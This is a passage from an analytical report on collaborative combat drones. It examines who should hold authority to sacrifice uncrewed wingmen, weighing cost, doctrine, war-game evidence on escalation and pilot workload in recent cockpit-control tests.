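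The Air Force's planners were more worried about *C*. Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators in May that only about 135 MQ-9 Reapers remained, 54 below the service's long-standing minimum, and that the Air Force wanted to buy back as many as it could. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Wilsbach said in June, "We're not in a crisis with the MQ-9 at the moment." Both officers could have been right, because a force can have enough aircraft for its current missions but no good way to replace them.

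By summer the Pentagon was looking for a drone that would cost less to lose. In a notice, its Defense Innovation Unit called reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against layered defences, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). In September Niemi told reporters that combat losses had sped up work on the Reaper's replacement and that the service needed aircraft "more attritable than the ones we've historically had", according to Janes. He also warned that buying the replacement the old way would produce a drone that cost about as much as an MQ-9, according to Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster*.

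That is awkward for the CCA, whose original price goal was close to the $30 million mark. Losses on the Reaper's scale would also be slow to replace. The Air Force wants 500 CCAs by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. A quarter of that fleet is 125 aircraft, while the first year's money would buy only about 30 to 40.

### Cheap and expensive aircraft in the Mitchell Institute's war games

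In July 2023 the Mitchell Institute ran a war game in which three "blue" teams used CCAs alongside crewed aircraft against China. The teams used the CCAs as sensors, decoys, jammers and weapon launchers, according to Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024). The CCA types ranged in price from $2 million to $40 million, and players preferred the cheaper, expendable ones, according to a Royal Australian Air Force summary.

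*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) presents the results. Participants said that large numbers of CCAs had forced China to use up many missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. For a decoy, *V* therefore includes the missile that the enemy fires at it.

That missile can be worth much more than its price if the enemy can't replace it soon. Replacement can be slow even for America, whose factories can make at most 96 THAAD interceptors a year. The Pentagon wants almost 2,600 over five years, but the American Enterprise Institute calculated in August 2026 that making them would take about 27 years at the current rate. If China's stocks were similarly slow to refill, a $2 million decoy that drew a single missile could be a good trade. A $40 million aircraft would have to draw many more missiles,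 or do something that the decoy could not.

The games are weaker evidence about how commanders would behave in a war. Players do not have to explain a lost squadron to anyone, and the value of each aircraft type depended on the price and abilities the designers gave it. War games have still affected what the Air Force buys. The service had planned a stealthy, high-end aircraft for Increment 2, but reconsidered after games suggested that large numbers of simpler ones would be more useful in the Pacific.

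### Putting a price on success

One objection is that *V* is arbitrary. Nobody can say whether destroying a radar is worth $40 million or $80 million, and for a $25 million aircraft the two figures give opposite answers. A commander who wanted to send the aircraft one way could pick the higher figure.

Part of this problem goes away if the commander counts in aircraft instead of dollars. With the invented probabilities, *V* must exceed 2.33 times *C* whatever the aircraft costs. The commander only has to decide whether certain success would be worth losing two or three wingmen. That is still a judgement, but officers can make it from experience.

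The stronger reply is that any choice implies a price for the pilot's life, even if nobody states it. Suppose a one-way flight by a $25 million wingman would leave the mission's chance of success unchanged but cut the risk of losing an F-35 and its pilot from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The commander would give up $17.5 million in expected wingman value and save about $3 million in expected fighter value, which is 3 per cent of $101 million. The net loss is about $14.5 million for a reduction of three percentage points in the risk to the pilot. A commander who believes these numbers and orders the flight therefore values the pilot's life at roughly $480 million or more, and one who refuses values it at less.

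This can reveal when the same headquarters values a pilot at $480 million on Monday and $48 million on Thursday, though it can't show the commander which value is right. With a $2.5 million wingman, the commander doesn't need to put a price on the pilot in this case, because the flight gives up only $1.75 million and the reduced risk to the fighter alone is worth $3 million.

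## Who has the authority to give up the aircraft

Authority to expend is the right, held or delegated in a chain of command, to order or accept the loss of an aircraft. A headquarters can calculate what a wingman is worth and send the pilot the result, but the pilot may act on it only if someone has granted that right. The right is separate from the technical ability to send a wingman to its destruction, which a pilot with a working link has even without permission and a general with permission may lack.

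### Who could hold the authority

The pilot who commands the wingman from a fighter usually has the most recent information and can act on it within seconds, unless flying the fighter takes all of the pilot's attention. Speed matters most when the fighter itself is in danger. Major General Jobe told reporters in 2022 that a crew in air combat can reach a point where it has to decide about its own survival, and that CCAs let the Air Force "manage risk in a different way", according to the U.S. Air Force transcript.

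The same danger can bias the pilot, because someone who might die in the next minute will readily give up a wingman. The air force will usually agree with that choice, since it wants the crew back, but it may object to losing a fifth wingman in one day. A pilot who loses contact with headquarters can still decide, using what he or she knew at take-off about the stock of aircraft.

A flight lead commands the whole formation, often four fighters, and knows how many wingmen and missiles it has left in total. Two pilots who see the same radar might each give up a wingman to destroy it, and the flight lead can stop the second one. Asking the flight lead takes a radio call of perhaps ten seconds. If the enemy shoots the flight lead down, another pilot takes command and must also receive authority over the wingmen. An order that named one person and no deputy would leave the surviving pilots without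 that authority.

In a two-seat fighter, one person can fly while the other commands the wingmen. The second crew member has the same information as the pilot and faces the same danger, but has more time to think. Jamming can cut the two off from everyone else but not from each other. The air force would have to settle in advance who has the final say when they disagree. The F-22 and F-35 have one seat each, so their pilots have nobody else on board to command the wingmen.

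An air battle manager directs many aircraft at once, often from a radar aircraft such as the Boeing E-7. Brown (2025), in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, describes the work as combining information, deciding quickly and coordinating different kinds of forces. The manager sees far more of the battle than a fighter pilot does, usually from a safer distance, but relies on radar and data links to do so. Jamming can therefore take away both the manager's view of the battle and the ability to direct aircraft.

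On missions close to friendly troops, a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) on the ground may control the wingman. The JTAC accompanies the troops and guides aircraft onto nearby targets. The JTAC can see how close the enemy is but knows little about how many wingmen the air force has left, and may lose radio contact when the unit comes under fire.

The commander of the air operation knows the state of the stock, the wider campaign and what the government wants to avoid, but using that knowledge takes time. The CATS Warrior circling 280 km out in the earlier example had fuel for a little over five minutes of waiting. If a reply from headquarters took six minutes, the aircraft would have passed its point of no return before the reply arrived. A commander who loses contact can influence the decision only through instructions given before take-off.

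### Authority over movement, weapons and loss

An air force can divide control of one wingman among several people. One may direct where it flies, another may authorise its use of weapons, and someone else may have the authority to expend it.

A missile test in Australia in December 2025 involved this kind of division. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a wingman Boeing developed there, took off separately from an E-7A radar aircraft and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter. According to Boeing (2025), an operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the MQ-28 to oversee its safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and tracked the target, a fighter-sized drone. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position, received permission from the E-7A and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reported that people gave only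 four commands.

The crew flying in formation with the wingman therefore did not authorise its shot. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described the MQ-28 as a loyal wingman to the E-7A and did not mention the fighter. Neither announcement identifies who could have accepted the loss of the MQ-28.

American public statements also concentrate on weapons. After a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, the U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCAs would not use weapons on their own and that a human operator would still decide whether to release one. Breaking Defense reported in July 2026 that Pentagon guidance lets CCAs manage their own flight paths but requires a human pilot to authorise an attack. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson,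 2025) finds the same division in most writing on these aircraft, with the software making the non-lethal decisions and a person authorising any attack.

This division leaves a gap, because the software could give up the aircraft without any person's agreement if the rules cover only weapons. Flying past the point of no return is a choice of flight path, as is flying towards a missile battery to draw its fire away from a fighter, and neither has to kill anyone. The gap is wider for the most independent aircraft Anderson describes, which would receive only occasional mission updates.

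Ordering a wingman to crash into a target requires authority over its movement, its weapons and its loss. Neither permission to lose the aircraft nor permission to attack with it is enough on its own. Ordering it home requires only authority over its movement, so an air force could sensibly let several people cancel a one-way mission but only one or two order it.

### What air forces have published about command

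The US Air Force plans to divide control of its wingmen by role, according to its 2026 slide briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. Maintenance crews will launch the aircraft, and air traffic controllers or software will handle them near the airfield. Several kinds of aircraft will be able to command them in combat, while command centres monitor and keep account of the whole force. The briefing describes the wingmen as "battle managed" in teams instead of flown. By November 2022, F-22 pilots, F-35 pilots and E-7 air battle managers had all controlled simulated wingmen, using them to intercept aircraft and fire missiles.

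None of this identifies who may accept a loss. The promise about weapons refers to a "human operator", which could mean a fighter pilot or a controller in an E-7. General White was slightly more specific about the Mojave test, describing the aircraft as firing within limits a pilot had set. The clearest public American statements on loss are still his and Jobe's remarks at the 2023 panel, where both placed the decision with a commander.

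The Royal Air Force's 2024 *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* sorts aircraft into three tiers by how readily the force can lose them. The tiers roughly match expendable, attritable and reusable. Tier 3 aircraft matter so much to how the force fights that planners must intend to get them back. One definition in the strategy allows the loss of a Tier 3 aircraft on the most valuable missions, but under another its loss is unacceptable. The strategy does not specify who would decide which missions qualify.

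The British strategy also calls "loyal wingman" an outdated term for an uncrewed aircraft that a crewed aircraft commands. It refers instead to "remote mission operators", who may be commanders or supervisors, and to the options that uncrewed aircraft give an "Operational Commander". According to the Royal Air Force, StormShroud, the first of these aircraft in service, blinds enemy radars to protect F-35B and Typhoon pilots. The pilots it protects need not be the people who command it.

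Australia has published the most about who did what in a trial. Six months before the missile test, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a simulated third, Boeing (2025) announced in June. This arrangement gives the operator a wide view and a crew to share the work. It also makes the E-7A a more valuable target, because shooting it down would remove the operator controlling the wingmen. Neither the company nor the government has published a rule about who would then take over.

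Chinese accounts suggest that this authority might fall to the person in the rear seat of a fighter. The two-seat J-20S led a formation over Beijing at the military parade of September 2025. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025) describes a concept in which artificial intelligence helps the person in the rear seat control several drones, which would fly ahead into dangerous airspace while the crewed aircraft stayed far behind. *Drones to become 'loyal wingmen' for China's advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets* (Chan) reports that state television had earlier called the rear-seat occupant a "weapons officer". *Two-seat J-20 emerges as potential combat C2 aircraft* (Kadidal) reports that the manufacturer, AVIC, says the J-20S could serve as a tactical command aircraft.

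Aita also reports Chinese officials as saying that the J-20S has fast links to satellites and ground radars. Those links would help the crew see more of the battle, but they could also let a headquarters watch the crew and overrule it. China has published no rule on whether the crew may give up a drone without permission. The public information comes from state media, officials at a parade briefing and a manufacturer promoting its aircraft, so it is a poor guide to how Chinese units would delegate the decision in practice.

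India's armed forces also favour control from the cockpit, at least in concept. The New Indian Express describes a fighter pilot controlling several uncrewed aircraft, partly through helmet-mounted controls. NATO has not yet written its doctrine. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a roadmap from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, puts writing it first among six lines of work.

### The cockpit or the command centre

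*Cockpit or Command Center?* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the fullest public comparison of the ways to command CCAs. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS wrote it with three American colonels. They imagined a coalition about a month into a war against a major power and worked through three possible air campaigns. For each mission, they weighed tactical responsiveness (the ability to react to sudden changes) against operational effectiveness (the ability to concentrate forces on the campaign's main aims).

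| Mission | Where CSIS would place control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking enemy fighters and air defences | Cockpit | The situation changes too fast for a distant headquarters |
| Defending against aircraft and missiles | Radar aircraft or command centre | One commander must coordinate aircraft, ships and missile batteries |
| Striking planned targets such as supply routes | Command centre | Success depends on careful target choice and timing with other forces |
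| Searching an area for mobile targets | Cockpit | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets will be |
| Supporting troops in combat | Controller on the ground | Conditions around the troops change quickly |

In the fighter example, two F-35s, each with four CCAs, meet more enemy aircraft than they expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the fighters pull back and regroup. She makes this decision from the cockpit because she has no time to consult a headquarters first.

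CSIS treats this as a change of task, but it is also a decision to risk losing the wingmen, because they stay behind with a superior enemy. At an illustrative $25 million each, the eight CCAs are worth $200 million, about the same as the two F-35s at roughly $101 million each. If the enemy destroyed all eight wingmen, the exchange would make sense mainly because it saved two pilots. A flight leader who is allowed to reassign the wingmen but not to accept their loss could not safely give that order.

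Another example supports giving this authority to the command centre. F-35s and CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when the command centre learns of an attack on a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. It sends the CCAs to defend that aircraft and leaves the F-35s to continue at greater risk. The F-35 pilots might well object, since they could not see the second threat. If they had already given up the CCAs, the command centre would have had none to send.

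Giving the command centre this authority also fits the way air forces already plan. Staff choose targets, match weapons to them and issue a daily air tasking order, which assigns missions to units. They will use the same process to decide what each CCA carries. CSIS therefore warns against letting "the lure of the fighter pilot" become a reason to dismiss central control.

CSIS recommends building networks flexible enough to support both arrangements. Pilots would need fast links and a set of prepared missions that they could assign quickly. CSIS wants the Air Force to test cockpit controls in large exercises such as Red Flag, where crews fly under something like the stress of combat, and to test command-post control in war games. The study itself used neither exercises nor war games and relied on history and invented campaigns. It covers who should assign tasks, but not who should accept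 losses. It makes a good case that one answer will not suit every mission, but it does not measure how much better a pilot or a headquarters would decide.

### The pilot's case and the headquarters' case

The case for letting the pilot decide is strongest when a delay would itself determine the outcome. A wingman flying at 790 km/h covers about 40 km in three minutes, which may take it out of reach of the target or into the range of another missile battery. The pilot also sees things that are hard to describe over a radio, such as how a damaged wingman is handling.

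Jamming strengthens this case. A short link between a fighter and its wingman is usually harder to jam than a long one to a headquarters. If only the headquarters could approve a loss, an enemy could protect a target by jamming the long link. The wingman would still work and its pilot would still be in contact with it, but the pilot couldn't get approval to sacrifice it.

The case for giving headquarters the authority rests partly on scarcity. A pilot who gives up a wingman gets the whole benefit at once, while crews who need that aircraft next week have to do without it. Each decision can look reasonable from the cockpit even when total losses are far more than the force can sustain. Headquarters can also compare competing claims on the aircraft from formations that know nothing about one another, as in the CSIS example of the distant attack.

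But distance from the fight can also bias the decision. A staff officer who has to report the number of wingmen every evening may be too reluctant to lose any, and can easily underestimate the danger to a particular crew when watching on a screen. More generally, the US Army's 1986 operations manual, quoted by CSIS, told commanders to push decisions down to the lowest practical level because too much central control "slows action and leads to inertia".

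### How a commander delegates a risk

In most militaries, a commander usually states before take-off how much risk is acceptable and for what purpose, and the people in the air decide within those limits. Officers call this mission command. In the US Air Force's version, a central commander sets the aims, intermediate centres distribute control, and crews choose how to carry out the task.

For wingmen, the commander might authorize a flight lead to give up two aircraft to protect the formation's crews or to destroy a particular radar, but none that carries a secret sensor. The flight lead could keep the authority over both losses or pass one to another pilot. That pilot could then give up a wingman without calling anyone if a missile threatened a fighter. A third loss, or a loss for another purpose, would need new permission.

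How many aircraft a force may lose depends heavily on who receives the permission. Suppose ten formations of four fighters fly each day, and the commander allows every pilot to lose one wingman a day. The force could lose 40 a day without anyone breaking a rule. At that rate, the roughly 150 CCAs that the US Air Force plans to have bought by the end of the decade would last less than four days. If the commander instead allowed each formation's flight lead to lose two a day, the force could lose at most 20 a day, and the same fleet would last about a week.

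Suppose the commander can accept the loss of only five aircraft a day. If headquarters decides on all five, it can approve the requests with the best reasons, but formations that have lost contact cannot ask. If five formations are each authorized in advance to give up one aircraft, they can act despite jamming, but some will not need the authority while other formations have none. A mixture seems best, perhaps with three authorizations given in advance to the formations with the most dangerous missions and two held at headquarters for requests.

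Delegation also needs a rule for changed circumstances, because a formation out of contact won't hear that the commander has withdrawn permission. Setting a time limit on the permission solves this, but the permission may then expire in the middle of a fight. The commander has to decide whether it would be worse for permission to lapse too early or to stand too long. Lapsing too early would probably be worse for an ordinary wingman defending a crew, while standing too long would be worse for a wingman sent to crash into a target.

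It makes more sense to let a pilot expose the aircraft to enemy fire than to let the pilot order it past the point of no return. Pilots often decide to accept exposure in seconds, and the aircraft may survive. A flight past the point of no return usually develops over minutes and makes the loss certain, so the pilot more often has time to ask for approval and has more reason to do so.

### How people react to the loss of a drone

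Another reason to keep the decision at a high level is that losing an aircraft can start or widen a conflict, a political risk that a fighter pilot cannot judge. The best evidence on this risk comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and US Air Force Reserve officer, who studied how people respond when an enemy shoots down a drone.

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes war games held at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to propose a response to the loss of a US reconnaissance aircraft. A fictional state called Katunia had shot it down over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams learned that the aircraft was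 an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) reports that all three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. As one participant put it, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The four teams instead proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, higher alert levels and shows of force.

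Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance of all three being in the crewed games was only 1 in 35.

A survey of 158 US military officers found a similar pattern. Lin-Greenberg gave them a comparable scenario and a choice of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot, so a pilot's death alone does not explain the difference.

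The drone teams still thought the loss had consequences. Three of the four worried about looking weak. One wanted fighters to escort later drone flights, which would have put crews back in danger to protect machines. Most of the drone teams thought the Predator too ordinary to justify a raid on the wreckage, but one planned to recover or destroy it if that proved easy, and an officer on another team said that losing a very sensitive aircraft might justify sending special forces or bombing the wreck.

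A real incident fits the pattern. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, more than four times the upper price goal for a CCA. Relations were already tense because the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran. President Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war.

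One incident cannot prove that, since Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war. Lin-Greenberg offers a closer comparison, between two incidents involving the same countries. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, the incidents differed in more than the presence of a crew.

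### What the political evidence implies for the decision

If these findings hold for wingmen, fear of retaliation is a weak reason to make a pilot ask headquarters before accepting each loss to enemy fire. A pilot who puts a wingman between a missile and a crewed fighter probably makes a political crisis less likely, because the crew's death would create much stronger pressure to strike back than the loss of the wingman.

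The evidence supports giving headquarters a larger part in deciding where wingmen fly at all. Leaders who expect a drone's loss to cause little trouble may send drones into more confrontations. Lin-Greenberg calls this problem "moral hazard" in a 2025 book described in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The other side may reason in the same way. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players could become more willing to shoot drones down when they expected little retaliation. Headquarters can judge these risks better than a pilot, who sees only one flight, because it can see how many flights have gone near a disputed border that month.

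Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to provoke stronger responses once they weaken a force's ability to operate, which would happen sooner in countries with small fleets. The games did not test this prediction, since each included only one loss. The prediction supports letting pilots give up a set number of aircraft, which headquarters can lower as total losses rise.

None of these studies tested the most aggressive kind of one-way mission, in which the wingman crashes into a target. They measured how a country reacts to losing its own drone, but such a crash is an attack on another country. The attacked country would respond to the damage and deaths, and the absence of a pilot might not soften its response at all. A commander therefore has a much stronger political reason to reserve the order to crash a wingman than to reserve the decision to risk one under fire.

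The games' findings about a Predator also may not apply to a wingman. The Predator was old, unarmed and flying alone, so shooting at it endangered nobody. An uncrewed wingman may carry missiles and fly near a crewed fighter, and a government could treat a shot at the wingman as a shot at the crew. The games were also set in a crisis short of war and involved American military personnel, not the civilian leaders who would usually decide whether to retaliate. They did not compare losses a pilot accepted with losses a general approved. A foreign government might not know the difference, but the pilot's own government would probably want to know who agreed to the loss before deciding how to respond.

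## What one pilot can order, supervise and judge in flight

A pilot with the authority to give up a wingman also needs a way to send the order and enough spare attention to decide well. Test flights since 2025 have shown that a fighter pilot can direct one uncrewed jet, but nobody has published a test of whether a pilot can judge when to give one up.

### From a tap on a screen to a manoeuvre

A fighter pilot chooses a task for the uncrewed wingman, usually on a touchscreen tablet, and the drone's software works out how to fly the task. When an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone in October 2025, each order went from the tablet to GRACE, a computing module that makes it easier to add software to the fighter. A radio in the F-22 then sent the order over a data link to a radio in the drone, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

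On board the drone, mission autonomy turns the order into a route and manoeuvres, and flight autonomy moves the controls. In an example Major General Jobe gave in 2022, reported in The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, a pilot can tell the drone to "fly formation off me", and settings chosen beforehand determine the details. The drone then reports back so the pilot can see whether it is doing what the order intended.

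Some people in the field want orders to state the acceptable risk as well as the task. A speaker on a 2023 panel, transcribed in AFA's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Vectors* (2023), argued for aircraft that could take an order of the form "here's your goals, here's your objectives, here's your risk" and carry it out within those limits. For example, a pilot might tell a wingman to search a valley, stay out of range of known missile batteries and turn back with its fuel reserve intact.

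With orders like that, a pilot could accept the loss of an aircraft just by relaxing a limit. Deleting the words "with its fuel reserve intact" might be enough. Such a quick change helps under fire, but it also makes a one-way order easy to send by accident. The screen would have to show this change differently from a change of altitude, and the wingman's reply would have to repeat the new limit, because the pilot cannot tell from "received" alone which version of the order the aircraft is following.

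### What pilots have ordered so far

General Atomics paid for the October 2025 flight and used its MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone, as a stand-in for a CCA. The flight took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range on 21 October, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), or on 17 October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. The companies released almost nothing about the mission. Lockheed Martin (2025) said the pilot sent "control directions" to the drone through an open interface in the cockpit.

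The second F-22 flight, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in February 2026, used government-supplied autonomy software. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes the two aircraft exchanging messages continuously while the drone used its own sensors to make some decisions. The pilot gave orders through Bashi, a control interface made by the software company Autonodyne, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026).

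That spring, according to Autonodyne, an F-35 pilot also used a Bashi tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 for three and a half hours. The orders went through satellites in low orbit, so the drone could fly beyond the horizon. AviationPros' *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration* presents the event as a step towards operational readiness, which is fair for the link and the software. But the event provides no evidence about workload in flight, because the F-35 was parked.

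A fighter pilot first commanded an actual CCA in flight in early October 2026. F-35s and other fighters had flown beside both CCA types over the summer, but their pilots had not controlled the CCAs (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In October, an F-22 pilot gave broad directives to a YFQ-44A, acting as what the Air Force called a "quarterback" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The pilot also sent mission plans, according to a Vietnamese news report (Soha, *Phi công F-22 lần đầu điều khiển UAV chiến đấu YFQ-44A Fury*).

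| Date | Commander | Aircraft commanded | Tasks made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Unspecified "control directions" | Lockheed Martin |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Fly between waypoints, patrol, engage simulated airborne threats | Air Force Times |
| Spring 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, pass on the tracks of other aircraft | AviationPros |
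| October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | Manoeuvre and perform simulated combat tasks | Stassis |

No published account of these flights mentions an order to accept the loss of the aircraft. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* points out that the Air Force has not disclosed which combat tasks the YFQ-44A simulated, so testers may have rehearsed such an order without announcing it. They could do this without losing an aircraft by setting a simulated point of no return well inside the wingman's real range, having the pilot order it across, and then bringing it home. Such a test would show whether the pilot noticed the fuel warning and whether flight autonomy tried to block the order.

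The next public evidence should come from Emerald Flag, the CCAs' first large exercise, in Florida. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Nevada. The Air Force had released no results by 5 December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the experimental CCA unit, said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer fighters in a small attack on enemy air power. He hoped to learn whether pilots came to trust the aircraft and whether "the button I push to say 'target'" worked. These aims are basic, so the exercise may not address when to give up a wingman.

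### Flying a fighter with a tablet

The tablet is the part of this arrangement that its makers doubt most. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, tried one in a jet and told a podcast in 2024 that "it was really hard to fly the airplane, let alone the weapon system", while also thinking about a second aircraft elsewhere. His admission carries some weight because his company sells the drones that pilots control this way. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said the same year that a touchscreen might be the fastest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state".

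Army helicopter pilots have met a similar problem. In October 2026 Major General Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation centre, said that several iPads in a cockpit gave pilots too much information, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. Baker preferred drones that, like the crews of scout helicopters in the past, could go around a threat without reporting every sighting to the cockpit.

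One alternative is to show the information where the pilot is already looking. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) reports that BAE Systems unveiled a helmet display in July 2026 that it hopes will turn fighter pilots into "one-person command centers". *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022), a Mitchell Institute paper, recommends building the controls into the fighter's own software instead of adding a separate device. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, writes that the designers of the F-4 fighter added a second seat because they feared that one person could not fly, work the radar and fire the missiles. Later cockpits handled information well enough for the F-15 to go back to one seat.

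The single-seat F-22 will be the first fighter to command CCAs. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on 1 December 2026 that the service would "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wanted the pilot's choices to feel as simple as using a phone, however complicated the systems behind them.

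### How many aircraft one pilot can manage

Proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and the Air Force has not decided how many a single person will control. Every flight in the table involved one CCA. F-35 pilots have used tablets to command several CCAs at once, but only in a Navy simulator, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*.

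In an earlier simulator experiment for the US Air Force, nine former military pilots each flew four air battles, commanding three drones and their own fighter against four enemy aircraft. They had ten minutes to win before a friendly bomber arrived and became vulnerable. Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, timed the pilots' actions on video and used the results to build a computer model of the pilot's workload. The model scores each task for the seeing, hearing, thinking and hand movement it requires, and adds the scores of tasks that overlap. A total above about 60 means the pilot has more work than he or she can do properly.

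In the model's simulated battles, an average of 1.58 of the four enemy aircraft survived against the fighter and its drones, compared with 3.78 against the fighter alone. Adding the drones raised the pilot's average workload by a quarter, from 33.8 to 42.3, which is still well below the limit. In a typical run, however, workload held at 40 to 42 while the pilot flew towards the enemy and supervised the drones, then exceeded the limit, reaching 61, when the attack began and a radio message came in. A second message pushed it over the limit again.

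Those workload peaks also matter for authority. A rule that makes a pilot ask the flight lead or a headquarters before losing a wingman adds a radio call, usually during an attack, when the pilot has no attention to spare. In the scores for individual tasks, sending a command to a drone scored between 6.6 and 7.3, and confirming one scored 4.2. Deciding whether to override a drone scored 11.2, about as much as scanning the sky for threats. A better button can make the order easier to send, but the pilot would still have to make the decision, which takes most of the effort.

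The workload figures come from the model, not from measurements of the nine pilots. Andrews and colleagues did not compare how many drones survived, because the fighter flying alone had none. The experiment therefore does not show how readily the pilots sacrificed their drones, although a battle ended as soon as all three were lost.

A German experiment measured pilots' workload more directly. Eight serving German Air Force pilots trained for two days on a simulated fighter, then flew six full missions each and afterwards rated their own effort on a standard questionnaire. They commanded small groups of uncrewed combat jets, and in some missions also a swarm of about ten small drones, and none reported feeling overwhelmed.

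Pilots' workload depended less on the number of aircraft than on how many things they had to command separately. In one mission, adding a swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft, yet the average workload stayed at 36.5 per cent because pilots gave orders to the swarm as if it were a single aircraft. In the hardest mission, workload averaged 49 per cent when pilots used a swarm of decoys to provoke enemy air defences. It averaged about 42 per cent when they let the combat jets find and attack missile sites by themselves inside a set area.

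But afterwards, three-quarters of the pilots who had delegated the attacks could not recall how many missile systems they had met or of what type. A pilot who does not know what is on the ground cannot estimate a wingman's chance of getting home, which is one of the few factors in the comparison that a pilot should know better than a headquarters. Making the aircraft more independent lets one pilot command more of them, but the pilot is then less able to judge each one.

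The German researchers were testing their own prototype and gave the number of jets only as below ten, so their results do not establish a maximum. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reviews research which found that software also raises the operator's workload when it keeps revising its plan. A wingman may do this often in a changing battle, which could make the pilot's workload higher than in a steady mission.

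Decisions about loss could overwhelm a pilot who manages ordinary tasks easily, as a rough calculation shows. If each decision needs 60 seconds of full attention, and a pilot in combat can spare 40 per cent of his or her attention for wingmen, each decision takes 150 seconds. The pilot has enough time to decide for one wingman in the position of the circling CATS Warrior, which has a little over five minutes before it can no longer return. If four wingmen reach that position together, the pilot can consider only two of them, and the software's default will determine whether the other two go home or pass the point of no return.

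The pilot could make one decision for all four wingmen, as the German pilots did with their swarm. That would take 150 seconds but might sacrifice four aircraft when one would have been enough. It would be better to make part of the decision early. In the American model, the pilot had about 20 points of spare capacity on the way to the fight and none at its peak. A pilot could use the quieter period to choose which wingman to risk first and for what purpose, and would then only have to confirm the choice.

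### Relying too much on the software

Pilots with little attention to spare will rely on the software's advice, and experiments have found that people often rely on such advice too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to miss problems the software has not flagged, and to follow its advice when better evidence in front of them contradicts it.

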